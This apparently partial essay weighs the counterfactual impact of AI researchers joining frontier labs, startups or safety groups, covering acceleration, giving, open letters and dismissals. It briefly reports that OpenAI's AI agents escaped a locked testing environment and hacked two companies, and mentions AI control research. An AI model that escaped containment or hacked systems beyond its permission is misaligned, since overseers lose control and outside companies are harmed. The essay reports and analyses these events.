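| A larger company buys it for its staff | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
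| It survives as a modest business | 14% | 50 | 7 |
| It becomes one of the most important AI companies | 1% | 5,000 | 50 |

The average value is 59.5. A researcher who increases the value by 3% in every case adds about 1.8 on average. She adds nothing in the most likely case, and more than four fifths of the average gain comes from the 1% chance of enormous success.

If the chance of enormous success is one in 500 rather than one in 100, the average falls to about 19.5 and her contribution to about 0.6. Hardly anyone can tell which of those chances a ten-person company has. This uncertainty alone can easily make an estimate of a startup's expected impact wrong by a factor of three, apart from any error in estimating how much the researcher contributes.

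The example also assumes that she adds 3% whatever happens. If the company grows to 5,000 people, she may have set the direction for all of them, or later hires may have rewritten everything she did. The ten-year results from Choi and colleagues suggest that early contributions can last, but they are averages over ordinary companies, very few of which would have grown a hundredfold.

When a larger company buys the startup, the researcher's effect depends on whether the buyer keeps the product, uses the technology in its own models, or shuts everything down and moves the staff to other projects. If the buyer is a frontier lab that would have hired her directly two years earlier, the main effect of joining the startup may be what she did during those two years.

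### Character.AI

A startup can quickly lose its founders and other employees, as Character.AI did. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, who had both worked at Google, founded it in November 2021 to let people talk to AI characters. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that investors valued it at more than $1 billion by March 2023, although it had no revenue. In 2024 the founders and dozens of other employees went to Google in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Google hired the founders and licensed the technology but didn't buy the company, as McKim (2026) explains in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*.

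Character.AI carried on without its founders, who had wanted to "bring personalized superintelligence to everyone on Earth". Karandeep Anand, who later became chief executive, said the company had given up on those aims, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. An early employee who joined for that mission would by then have been working on something else, unless she had left with the founders.

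In September 2026 Disney hired Anand as its chief technology officer, and he took much of his technical team with him (Siegler, 2026, *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October and agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million.

The difference between $2.7 billion and $20 million is a poor measure of the value of the people who left for Google. Two years passed between the two prices, and the $20 million covered only part of what remained. The larger price also reflected how much Google feared losing Shazeer to a competitor, though it kept him only until June 2026, when he moved to OpenAI.

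Losing the founders may not have caused the bankruptcy either. Families of young users who had died or harmed themselves sued the company, and it said in court filings that the legal costs had contributed to its failure. It also said that the business would have been unsustainable even without those costs (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The founders may have left partly because they saw these problems coming.

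The case is more informative about where startup employees end up. Somebody choosing between Character.AI and Google in 2022 might have been at Google by the end of 2024 either way. If she had joined Character.AI and stayed there, she might have been at Disney by the autumn of 2026. Her choice would still have affected what she worked on for two years, and perhaps which technology Google licensed. But comparing a whole career at one company with a whole career at the other would exaggerate the difference.

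### Discovery Loop

A startup can also have more money per person than many research groups at a frontier lab. Discovery Loop, which builds AI systems to solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering, had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 people by the beginning of December 2026, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, had founded it in August with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all four had been AI leaders at Google.

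The money comes to about $28 million per person, enough for about three years of spending at OpenAI's 2025 rate of roughly $9.5 million per researcher. Dean writes that the company already runs experiments on a scale comparable to much larger organisations. A ten-person startup that has raised $5 million has $500,000 per person, less than a fiftieth as much, and couldn't give a researcher anything close to the same computing power.

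Such differences are now normal. Funding rounds of at least $100 million took 87.5% of the money that venture investors put into US companies in the first half of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). We can therefore infer very little about m from the fact that a researcher is joining a startup.

A 44th employee would increase Discovery Loop's staff by 2.3%. With b at 0.3, she would make it about 0.7% faster, so it would be two and a half days ahead after a year. That is less than the 11 days at a ten-person startup but more than 20 times the 2.6 hours at a lab with 1,000 researchers.

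She and anyone else hired before the following August would also count as early joiners. At the company's present growth rate, that could be more than 100 people, and the hundredth will probably have less influence than the fifth. Dean writes that within days of the launch, the company had built its own systems for storing files, tracking code changes and scheduling experiments. Whoever designed those systems shaped the work of everyone who joined later.

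Discovery Loop received thousands of applications within 24 hours of its launch and held more than 400 in-person interviews, so its second choice for any one post is likely to be very good. Unlike most startups, however, it may have enough money to hire both candidates.

The qualities that make a startup likely to succeed can also make its employees easier to replace. Choi and colleagues found that startups whose founders had earned more in their previous jobs were more likely to survive and grow, and tended to attract early employees who had also been highly paid. They couldn't tell how much of the success came from the people and how much from the ideas that had attracted them. Either way, the researcher may be choosing between an obscure company that would struggle to replace her and a famous one that is more likely to matter.

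Even the famous startup, Discovery Loop, isn't entirely separate from the large labs. Its investors include Alphabet, Google's parent company, so if the four founders succeed, their former employer will own part of the result.

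## Whether the added work does good or harm

Speeding up an employer's work is good only if v, the value to the world of each unit of that work, is positive. Suppose v is −1, the researcher would do 10 units of work, and the candidate she displaces would certainly have got the job and done 9. She does 1 unit more harm than he would have in that job. If he then does 9 units of equally harmful work at another lab, her counterfactual impact is −10. If he goes into safety research worth 3, her impact is +2, even though all her own work is harmful.

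Nobody can measure v directly, but we can split it into parts:

v = benefit to users + (acceleration × value of acceleration) + (risk reduction × value of risk reduction)

Acceleration is how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of the work, where "powerful" means at least as capable as people at most jobs. Risk reduction is how much the work lowers the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe, apart from any change in when it arrives. People who agree about what a researcher does can still disagree about whether v is positive, often because some want powerful AI as soon as possible and others want it to come later.

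### Whether faster progress is good

The usual case against speeding up AI is that safety researchers and governments need time. 80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised August 2024) argues that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe and that bringing it forward leaves less time to prevent one. The review also gives reasons speed might help. If researchers hold back while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, progress could later come in a rush, leaving little time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe. An unusually careful company that moves quickly might also keep less careful ones from causing trouble.

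*why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* takes the opposite view. It argues that faster AI progress should speed up medical progress, so a delay would lead to the deaths of people whom new treatments would have saved. The essay considers these deaths far more predictable than any effect on the distant future. It also argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and that pausing AI development would interrupt the same process. It would still support a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by 10 percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by 1 point.

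A rough break-even point lies between those two trades. About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), or 62 million a year, which is nearly 0.8% of everyone alive. If powerful AI would have saved all of them, and a catastrophe would kill everybody, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points. The one-year delay in the essay's example lowers the risk by about 13 times the break-even figure, and the ten-year delay lowers it by about an eighth of the break-even figure per year. The break-even figure falls to 0.4 points if AI would save only half the people who die.

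It falls much further for anyone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. The essay argues against counting them, because AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably build a civilisation of their own. This is a consolation only if that civilisation would be worth having.

Bostrom also counts only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and about 1,400 years if it keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everybody, a launch raises life expectancy when

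(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety improves, the best delay is often a few years. For many settings he favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. On that view a capabilities researcher does good by getting the world there sooner, but only if somebody then pauses. Bostrom's preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that an overall verdict would need other important factors that the paper leaves out.

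The comparison with planes has a weakness too, because engineers survive a plane crash and can fix the design. Reed (2026) interviewed Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Irving thinks developers can retry a capabilities experiment that fails, but a serious enough failure to control a superintelligence may be irreversible.

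### Capabilities, safety and product work at a lab

A capabilities researcher affects the speed of AI progress most directly, though how much depends on what she works on. 80,000 Hours thinks that larger training runs probably contribute most, and that better algorithms and data may also matter a lot. Fine-tuning a finished model or building an application on it contributes less to the next generation of models, but it gives users a better product now and brings in money for the next training run.

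Her work can also affect other labs. If she publishes it or it leaks, they speed up too, and news of a rival's progress may make them hurry. But labs compete for the same chips, staff and investors, so slower progress at other labs may offset part of her lab's gain. An average researcher who adds 2.6 hours a year at a large lab could therefore bring powerful AI forward by more or less than that.

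Because of these spillovers, what a lab does with a result may matter as much as the result. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects the views of eleven experts on whether people worried about AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. One thinks published work on the main obstacles to powerful AI, such as the cost of training large models, is probably harmful on balance, but not obviously so. Another considers it unacceptable to publish such advances, or to show off products so exciting that more people start AI companies.

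Safety research can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is widely considered a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful. Safety work can add to risk if it hides signs of a deeper problem or makes a company willing to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Methods that work on today's models may also fail on stronger or different ones. Irving told Reed about Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that was fairly good at answering factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered the questions properly but would write horribly racist poems.

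A safety researcher can do good on balance even if she speeds AI up. Suppose that a year's delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. An hour of acceleration would then raise the risk by about one in a million. If a thousand safety researchers together lower the risk by 10 points, the average one lowers it by 0.01 points, enough to make up for three and a half days of acceleration. If their work has no effect on the risk, however, any acceleration they cause only adds to it.

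### What changes at a startup

A researcher at a new lab may do the same kinds of work, but she also helps add a competitor. Irving thinks that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could substantially slow AI development if they agreed to, and every successful new lab adds somebody who has to agree. If each lab independently had a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them kept to it would be 53% with six labs and 48% with seven. Real labs watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but an agreement probably still gets harder to reach as the number of labs grows.

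One of the anonymous experts believes that the risk from AI depends mainly on whether the first two to five labs to develop it can trust each other enough to prevent many smaller ones from forming. This expert thinks that basic capabilities work at a small lab is probably fine if the lab doesn't advance the state of the art. But a new lab's investors presumably hope it will. Most of a startup's expected value comes from the small chance that it becomes enormously successful, and most of its expected harm may come from that same chance.

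Anthropic was once the new competitor, and it may have made other labs more careful. In 2023 it published a policy on the safety measures it would take as its models became more capable. According to 80,000 Hours, the policy seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which created similar frameworks over the following year. A researcher considering a new lab could ask what it would do that existing labs don't, and whether those labs could copy it.

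Companies that build products on other people's models have a smaller effect on the speed of AI progress, and 80,000 Hours lists them among the alternatives to a frontier lab. But they still pay the labs for access. Suppose a ten-person startup spends $3 million a year on Anthropic's models, and an eleventh employee raises this by 7%, or $210,000. If Anthropic spent all of that on computing power, its total would rise by about 0.001%, based on its spending in the first half of 2026. With elasticities of 0.3 for researchers and 0.7 for compute, the lab would gain about four minutes of progress a year.

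The gain is smaller if the lab spends most of the $210,000 on answering the startup's requests, or if a competitor would have won the same customers and used the same models. It is larger if investors respond to the rising revenue by giving the lab several times as much. Ten times as much would bring the gain to about 43 minutes, still well below the 2.6 hours from joining the lab as a researcher.

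The benefit to users may matter more. Irving thinks people have barely learned to use existing models well, and that the economy could keep gaining from them for years even if labs stopped training new ones. If he is right, a startup that gets an existing model working in hospitals can do a lot of good without further progress at the frontier.

For a safety company, the value of the added work, v, depends mostly on whether labs act on its findings or use its products. Tools for looking inside a model might help a lab discover dangerous behaviour or train stronger models more cheaply. A company that earns money from labs also has a reason not to criticise them in public.

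### Good work at a harmful company

Someone who thinks a lab does harm overall might still do good by working there. Carlsmith made this argument in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in November 2025, when he left a large philanthropic funder to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He grants that by default an employee strengthens whatever the institution is doing, for better or worse. But an employee's own work may prevent more harm than she adds by strengthening the lab. Suppose a lab does 10,000 units of harm a year, and she adds 3 units by making it 0.03% more effective. If she also prevents 5 units by making its models safer, she reduces the total harm by 2 units.

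Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be and doesn't think his decision depends on it. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that a fair comparison must also consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

He had an obvious interest in his conclusion, and he showed the essay to Anthropic before publishing it. But the essay is not flattering to the company. He gives the technology at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and he thinks a wiser world wouldn't allow Anthropic or anyone else to build superintelligence yet. He is also wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing good things that would badly damage its business.

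His argument therefore works best for jobs that would do good even if the company behaved badly. 80,000 Hours gives the example of information security. Preventing the theft of a powerful model is probably good even if its owner is irresponsible, but the same isn't true of promoting the company.

80,000 Hours generally advises against work whose main effect is to bring powerful AI closer. It thinks this describes the vast majority of jobs at frontier labs, including sales and recruitment, and recommends avoiding them unless the researcher greatly trusts the company's leaders. It favours some jobs in safety research, governance and security. When announcing the revised review, Koehler (2024) said that the events of the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about frontier companies.

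In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, Mowshowitz said it is very reasonable to join a lab for genuine safety work, after checking that the work won't end up improving capabilities. But he strongly objected to helping build more capable models to gain career capital or influence.

80,000 Hours also rejects the defence that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. As in 2015, it argues that the person with the offer is probably better than the next candidate, and it adds that high pay and fast hiring suggest the labs are short of people. The shortage is the better reason. Her advantage over the next candidate is typically only 5% to 10% of the work, but if the lab would have hired them both, all of the harm she does is additional. The review also says that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. This difficulty is a good reason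 to distrust precise estimates, but it doesn't show that the effect is small.

#### Can one more safety researcher improve the odds?

Some opponents of frontier labs think that even safety researchers can't do much good there. They argue that labs are under enormous pressure to build stronger models, so most of their safety work ends up enabling or excusing this, and one more researcher won't substantially improve humanity's chances.

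Defenders of the labs call this selective fatalism. They argue that if the labs have a 20% chance of making superintelligence safe, a researcher who raises it to 20.01% saves, on average, 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive. The critics reply that she may do more harm than that by speeding up the lab, if other researchers would have found better solutions given more time.

It is also inconsistent to divide the benefits among thousands of people but not the harm. If one more researcher contributes too little to make AI safer, she presumably also contributes too little to make it arrive much sooner. Critics can answer that labs use every discovery that makes models stronger and ignore many that would make them safer. That may be true, but they would need evidence that labs behave this way.

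Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he says that people who think catastrophe is very likely and safety research is hopeless see an indefinite pause as the only way out, and working at a lab doesn't help bring one about. People who think humanity will probably be all right and that nobody can stop AI anyway are much keener on joining labs. Todd's own view is that "it's complicated". He also warns that it is very convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous company that pays extremely well.

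### One researcher in 6,000

One of the anonymous experts defends capabilities jobs by arguing that a single researcher hardly matters. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more would increase their number by 1/6,000. The expert thinks someone worried about AI risk could easily offset that small contribution by learning from other fields and influencing how labs behave. 80,000 Hours, which quotes the argument in its career review, is wary of it because people could use such reasoning to justify unethical actions, but thinks it has some merit.

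A small share of a very large effect can still be large. If all capabilities research together raised the risk of human extinction by 1 percentage point, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and one researcher's 1/6,000 share would be about 13,000. The benefits have to be divided the same way, so a researcher who takes responsibility for only 1/6,000 of the harm can't credit herself with changing the norms of the whole field.

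The expert could reply that far fewer people work on safety, so each of them accounts for a larger share of the benefits. If there are 1,000 safety researchers, one more adds 1/1,000 to their number. This is a good argument for doing safety research, but it helps justify a capabilities job only if the researcher later moves into safety or makes her lab more careful in the meantime, and she may do neither.

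The fraction is also doubtful, because most people at a conference don't train frontier models. Mowshowitz put the number directly advancing the frontier at hundreds, or perhaps the low thousands. If it is 1,000, one more person increases the workforce by six times the fraction the expert supposed. But with b at 0.3, that makes progress only about 1/3,300 faster, which is less than twice the expert's figure. This estimate is for an average researcher. It could be much too low for an exceptional one, since another of the experts says that top researchers and engineers single-handedly account for a large part of the field's progress.

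The argument also depends on the expert's belief that reaching powerful AI sooner wouldn't reduce safety much. Someone who thinks each year of delay would greatly reduce the risk can't rely on this argument.

### Safety research inside and outside the labs

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, an essay by someone about to join a lab's safety team, lists the advantages of doing safety work inside a lab. Researchers there have access to unreleased models, plenty of compute and experienced colleagues. Their route to impact is also shorter, because an outsider has to hope that the people who train the models will read her work, believe it and change what they do.

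Getting a lab to use a good idea may be harder than having one. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's team working on the safety of highly capable AI, told Wiblin that the team has plenty of ideas and mostly needs people who can put them into practice. The company's Gemini models have to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as responding quickly and speaking many languages, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make something else worse.

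Suppose a lab has twenty useful ideas but can carry out only five a year. Another idea from an outsider adds nothing that year unless it is better than one of those five, but an employee who lets the lab carry out a sixth adds that idea's full value.

Ideas from outside the labs can still be very useful to them. Shah said the most useful outside research for DeepMind had probably been on AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Redwood Research, a small independent organisation, pioneered it. Shah expects DeepMind will probably rely on this approach in the medium term to argue that Gemini is safe to use inside the company. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, most promising approaches to AI safety began outside the labs, where researchers are freer to choose their own questions.

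Outsiders can also say publicly that a lab was wrong to release a model. Lab employees may need permission to discuss their work, and the company may use their work for "safetywashing", or advertising its concern for safety without becoming any safer. Joining a lab doesn't guarantee access to compute either. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its compute to one safety team, but the team reportedly didn't get it, and several senior members left in 2024.

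Irving thinks many safety researchers at labs should move to governments or nonprofits. He agrees it would probably be bad if they all left, but labs already have a lot of safety researchers, so he expects one more to add less there than elsewhere. At the UK AI Security Institute, he found that governments paid more attention to outside research when another government presented it. He also thinks researchers exaggerate how much their own projects depend on them, since a lab would probably continue some of the work after they left.

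Carlsmith has a related worry that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people concerned about AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and leave other organisations short of staff. He joined anyway because he thought his project would go better there.

Shah thinks company safety teams probably do more than anyone else, on a technical level, to make AI systems safe. That could be true of the teams' total work even if Irving is right that the next person would do more good elsewhere. They disagree more directly about whether labs still need people, and each has an interest in the answer. Shah was recruiting for DeepMind, and Irving has since co-founded a nonprofit, Resolution, which is also hiring.

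An engineer who is good at getting changes into a finished model may be most useful at a lab, while someone with an unusual research idea or a talent for explaining AI to officials may do more good outside one. A researcher with offers from a lab's safety team and a safety startup could ask the team which of its proposals reached a released model in the past year, and ask the startup which labs have changed anything because of its work.

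## Giving, dissent and later work that a replacement would not do

Two researchers who are equally good at a job can still differ in what else they do. One might give away a third of her pay, object when the company breaks a promise, and later leave to advise a government, while the other spends his salary and keeps out of arguments. In the formula, these differences count toward o, the value of what she would do that a replacement would not. If the company would certainly have hired him in her place, the difference in their work there is zero, so her impact comes entirely from o and from what he does instead of working there.

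We can split o into three parts:

o = e − e₀ − p·e′

Here e is the value of what she does besides the work if she takes the job, and e₀ is the value of what she would have done along the same lines without it. What the displaced candidate would have done besides the work in her place is e′. (Whatever he gives away or speaks up about in his next job counts in r.)

Suppose a lab pays a researcher $1 million a year and she gives away 30%, or $300,000. She would have given $60,000 a year from an ordinary salary, and the displaced candidate would have given $20,000 a year from the lab salary. If p is 0.8, o is 300,000 − 60,000 − 16,000, or $224,000 a year. If the displaced candidate would also have given 30%, o is zero.

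### When the other candidate wants the same things

Most people who apply to a charity care about its cause. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an EA Forum post by someone who works in policy, is about what difference a person can make when the next candidate would have had similar aims. It lists four suggestions: taking a job nobody else will do, doing a job better than the next candidate would, freeing that candidate for other work, and proposing projects that colleagues wouldn't have thought of. Only the last belongs in o, since the others are already in p, q and r.

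A commenter adds that some people free up their colleagues' time, such as a lawyer who saves an organisation four years of paperwork annually. Someone correctly replies that this makes no difference if the next lawyer would have saved the same four years.

The post excludes earning to give and party politics, where the next candidate may well have different aims. Frontier labs fall between charities and banks in how likely the next candidate is to share the researcher's aims. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism. So a researcher who picks a lab because its staff share her concerns should expect a smaller o there than at a lab where few people do. The same applies to startups, since a company selling safety tools probably attracts people like her, while one selling software to accountants may not.

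### Money

The best evidence on giving by lab staff concerns Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 all seven co-founders pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Forbes then estimated that wealth at about $3.7 billion each, so the pledges would total about $21 billion. Other employees had committed shares that could be worth billions, and the company said it would match them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that in February Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares.

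These are mostly pledges, and nobody seems to have published how many employees made them or how much charities have received. The average employee's stake of more than $40 million is a poor guide to what someone joining now would get, since early staff received their shares when the company was worth far less. She would need to ask whether the company's match still applies to new recruits.

At a startup that pays $200,000, giving 30% comes to $60,000, no more than she would have given anyway. Her shares might let her give more. Suppose she gets 0.5% of the company, later funding rounds dilute this to 0.25%, and the company has a 1% chance of ending up worth $10 billion. The shares are then worth $250,000 on average, and 30% of that is $75,000. This equals about four months of the extra giving at the lab, and there is a 99% chance that she would have nothing from the shares to give.

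The value of donating the lab money depends on who else is giving. If funding for a cause doubles and each extra dollar then does half as much good, her $224,000 does as much good as $112,000 did before. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, a December 2025 online discussion among donors, one commenter expected a lot of new money for interpretability but little for groups that want to pause AI. A lab employee can therefore have a larger effect by giving to something her colleagues won't support.

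Her donations could still matter more than her work. She might, for example, pay for one additional safety researcher for as long as she stays at the lab. By the earlier estimates, an average safety researcher could make up for three and a half days of acceleration, while ten years of average capabilities research adds at most 26 hours. But her donation has this effect only if the nonprofit can find another good person to hire. If safety groups have money but lack people, she would have done more by applying to work at one.

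### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (full text in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026).

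Mowshowitz quotes a count in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and look too high for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so their true shares are probably larger. Very few signatories worked at startups. A copy of the first day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and only 18 from everywhere else, though the first name is John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines.

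It is hard to separate the letter's effect from that of other events. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this shook Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who later said on a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development.

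Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws used its language in their own letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), which urged labs to cooperate to "pace the frontier". A week later, Altman and Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). But between the endorsement and that call, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one, Fortune (2026) reports. The letter OpenAI had endorsed asked only for tools to slow down later, so the endorsement committed the company to little and the training didn't contradict it.

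Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the letter for playing down the danger. Mowshowitz would also have preferred a stronger letter, but thinks the cautious wording allowed many more people to sign.

An earlier letter, in which nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of their AI, did worse, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI took on Pentagon work anyway. When staff raised concerns, Altman told them "You don't get to weigh in on that", The Decoder reports. The two letters had similar numbers of signatures, but only "Pacing the Frontier" had the support of the companies' leaders. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that a staff letter works best when executives are already willing to accept what the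 staff want.

#### Does one more signature matter?

Suppose the letter lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is probably generous. If each of its about 1,200 signatures contributed equally, each would have lowered the risk by roughly one in 1.2 million. If a year's delay lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, one signature would offset 43 minutes of acceleration.

The effect probably isn't proportional, since few readers would react much differently to 1,201 names than to 1,200. If twice as many signatures would have made the letter only 10% more effective, one more would offset about six minutes. Either way, the signature offsets less than the 2.6 hours that an average capabilities researcher adds in a year at a large lab.

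We also have to subtract the chance that the displaced candidate would have signed. For a typical Anthropic employee, that chance is about a tenth, which would leave nine tenths of the effect. The chance of signing is presumably higher among researchers.

A famous name adds much more than an anonymous one, and 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Whoever wrote the letter and persuaded the chief scientists to sign it also contributed far more than one part in 1,200. But after the Hugging Face break-in, somebody else might well have organised a similar letter within a month or two.

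### Pressure from inside

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers with great influence over OpenAI and its rivals. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. Researchers and other employees say they helped push the company towards working with state lawmakers.

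The company's spokesperson instead said that the pace of the technology ultimately drives its policy. Curi's sources also say that executives were reacting to a public backlash against AI and wanted to shape the regulation they expected. If so, OpenAI might have supported the same bills even if its staff had been quieter, though perhaps somewhat later.

The leverage a researcher gains by threatening to resign depends on how much the lab would lose if they left. The lab might lose a great deal if the researcher could rebuild a key system at a rival, but it would lose very little if an ordinary recruit left and the successor did 90% to 95% as much. Ordinary staff have leverage when they act together. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* credits employees' support with keeping Altman in his job after OpenAI's board tried to remove him in 2023. The essay also notes that many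 safety-focused employees, some of them very senior, left in spring 2024 because internal pressure hadn't persuaded the leadership to give safety enough priority.

Some researchers have more influence by leaving. Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher, joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The AI Tipping Point* that the resignation drew public attention to AI safety. But Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon had revealed no private information and accused neither company of specific wrongdoing.

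The decision to join a lab deserves only part of the credit for the effect of a warning like this. Coxon spent about three years making models more capable before he gave it, and that work counts against the warning if faster progress does harm. Another insider might have said much the same thing that autumn. A researcher who joins a lab planning to resign in protest would be accepting a definite downside for a chance that somebody will listen.

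#### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few details.

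Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the three say he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

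Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the three shared. Even if OpenAI was right about them, employees may become less willing to talk to outside evaluators if they don't know what they're allowed to share. A researcher who expects most of her impact at a lab to come from speaking up should allow for the chance that she will lose her job for it. Before joining, she should ask what she may share with evaluators and who decides.

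### Influence over a company's decisions

An employee of a ten-person startup has less use for open letters, because such a small company gets little public attention, but she can talk to the founders every day. Whether this gives her more influence than she would have at a lab depends on how much each company's decisions matter and how likely she is to change one.

Voting gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose she and ten others at a startup decide something by majority, and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. Her vote is decisive if the others split five to five, which happens about 25% of the time. At a lab with 1,000 other voters, the chance of an even split is about 2.5%. The group is about 100 times as large, but her chance of deciding the result is only about ten times smaller. Her vote would therefore have more expected impact at the lab if the lab's decision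 mattered more than about ten times as much as the startup's.

However, even a slight lean among the others can change this result greatly. If each of them has a 55% chance of favouring one side, the chance of an even split is 23% among ten people but only about one in 6,000 among 1,000. She has almost no chance of making the difference on a question where most of the lab already leans one way.

Companies aren't run by vote, so a founder may ignore all ten employees. Someone in the right post at a lab of a thousand people can also have much more than a thousandth of the influence. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led work on its framework for handling dangerous capabilities and was responsible for the safety reports on twelve model releases. He later wrote in *The Atlantic* that he and his colleagues were so busy rushing from one release to the next that they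 hardly had time to consider fundamental changes. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (经叔, 2026), a Chinese article about people leaving AI labs, describes his essay.

The same article reports on interviews that *New York* magazine published on October 5 with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had tried to change OpenAI from within. He recalled that its leaders were very good at listening to everyone's concerns and saying they agreed, but then did nothing. All eight had left, and employees who got what they asked for probably had less reason to leave.

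The startup's advantage is greatest before it has decided what to sell, which customers to refuse and whether to publish its research. An early joiner who persuades the founders to rule out a harmful product may affect everything the company does later. But most startups close, and the decisions she influenced then no longer matter.

### What people do afterwards

A lab job can also matter because of what it leads to. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, labs are among the best places to learn practical AI research and engineering, and former employees find it easy to raise money for companies. People outside the industry take their opinions seriously, and a former OpenAI employee has testified to a US Senate committee about AI safety. The high pay lets people save enough to take risks later.

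Former lab staff have gone on to very different things:

- Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, an independent organisation that wants to audit AI companies.
- Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year and now publishes forecasts with the AI Futures Project.
- Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, went to Anthropic in 2024, and has since left that too.
- Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, founded Safe Superintelligence and raised more than $1 billion, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025).

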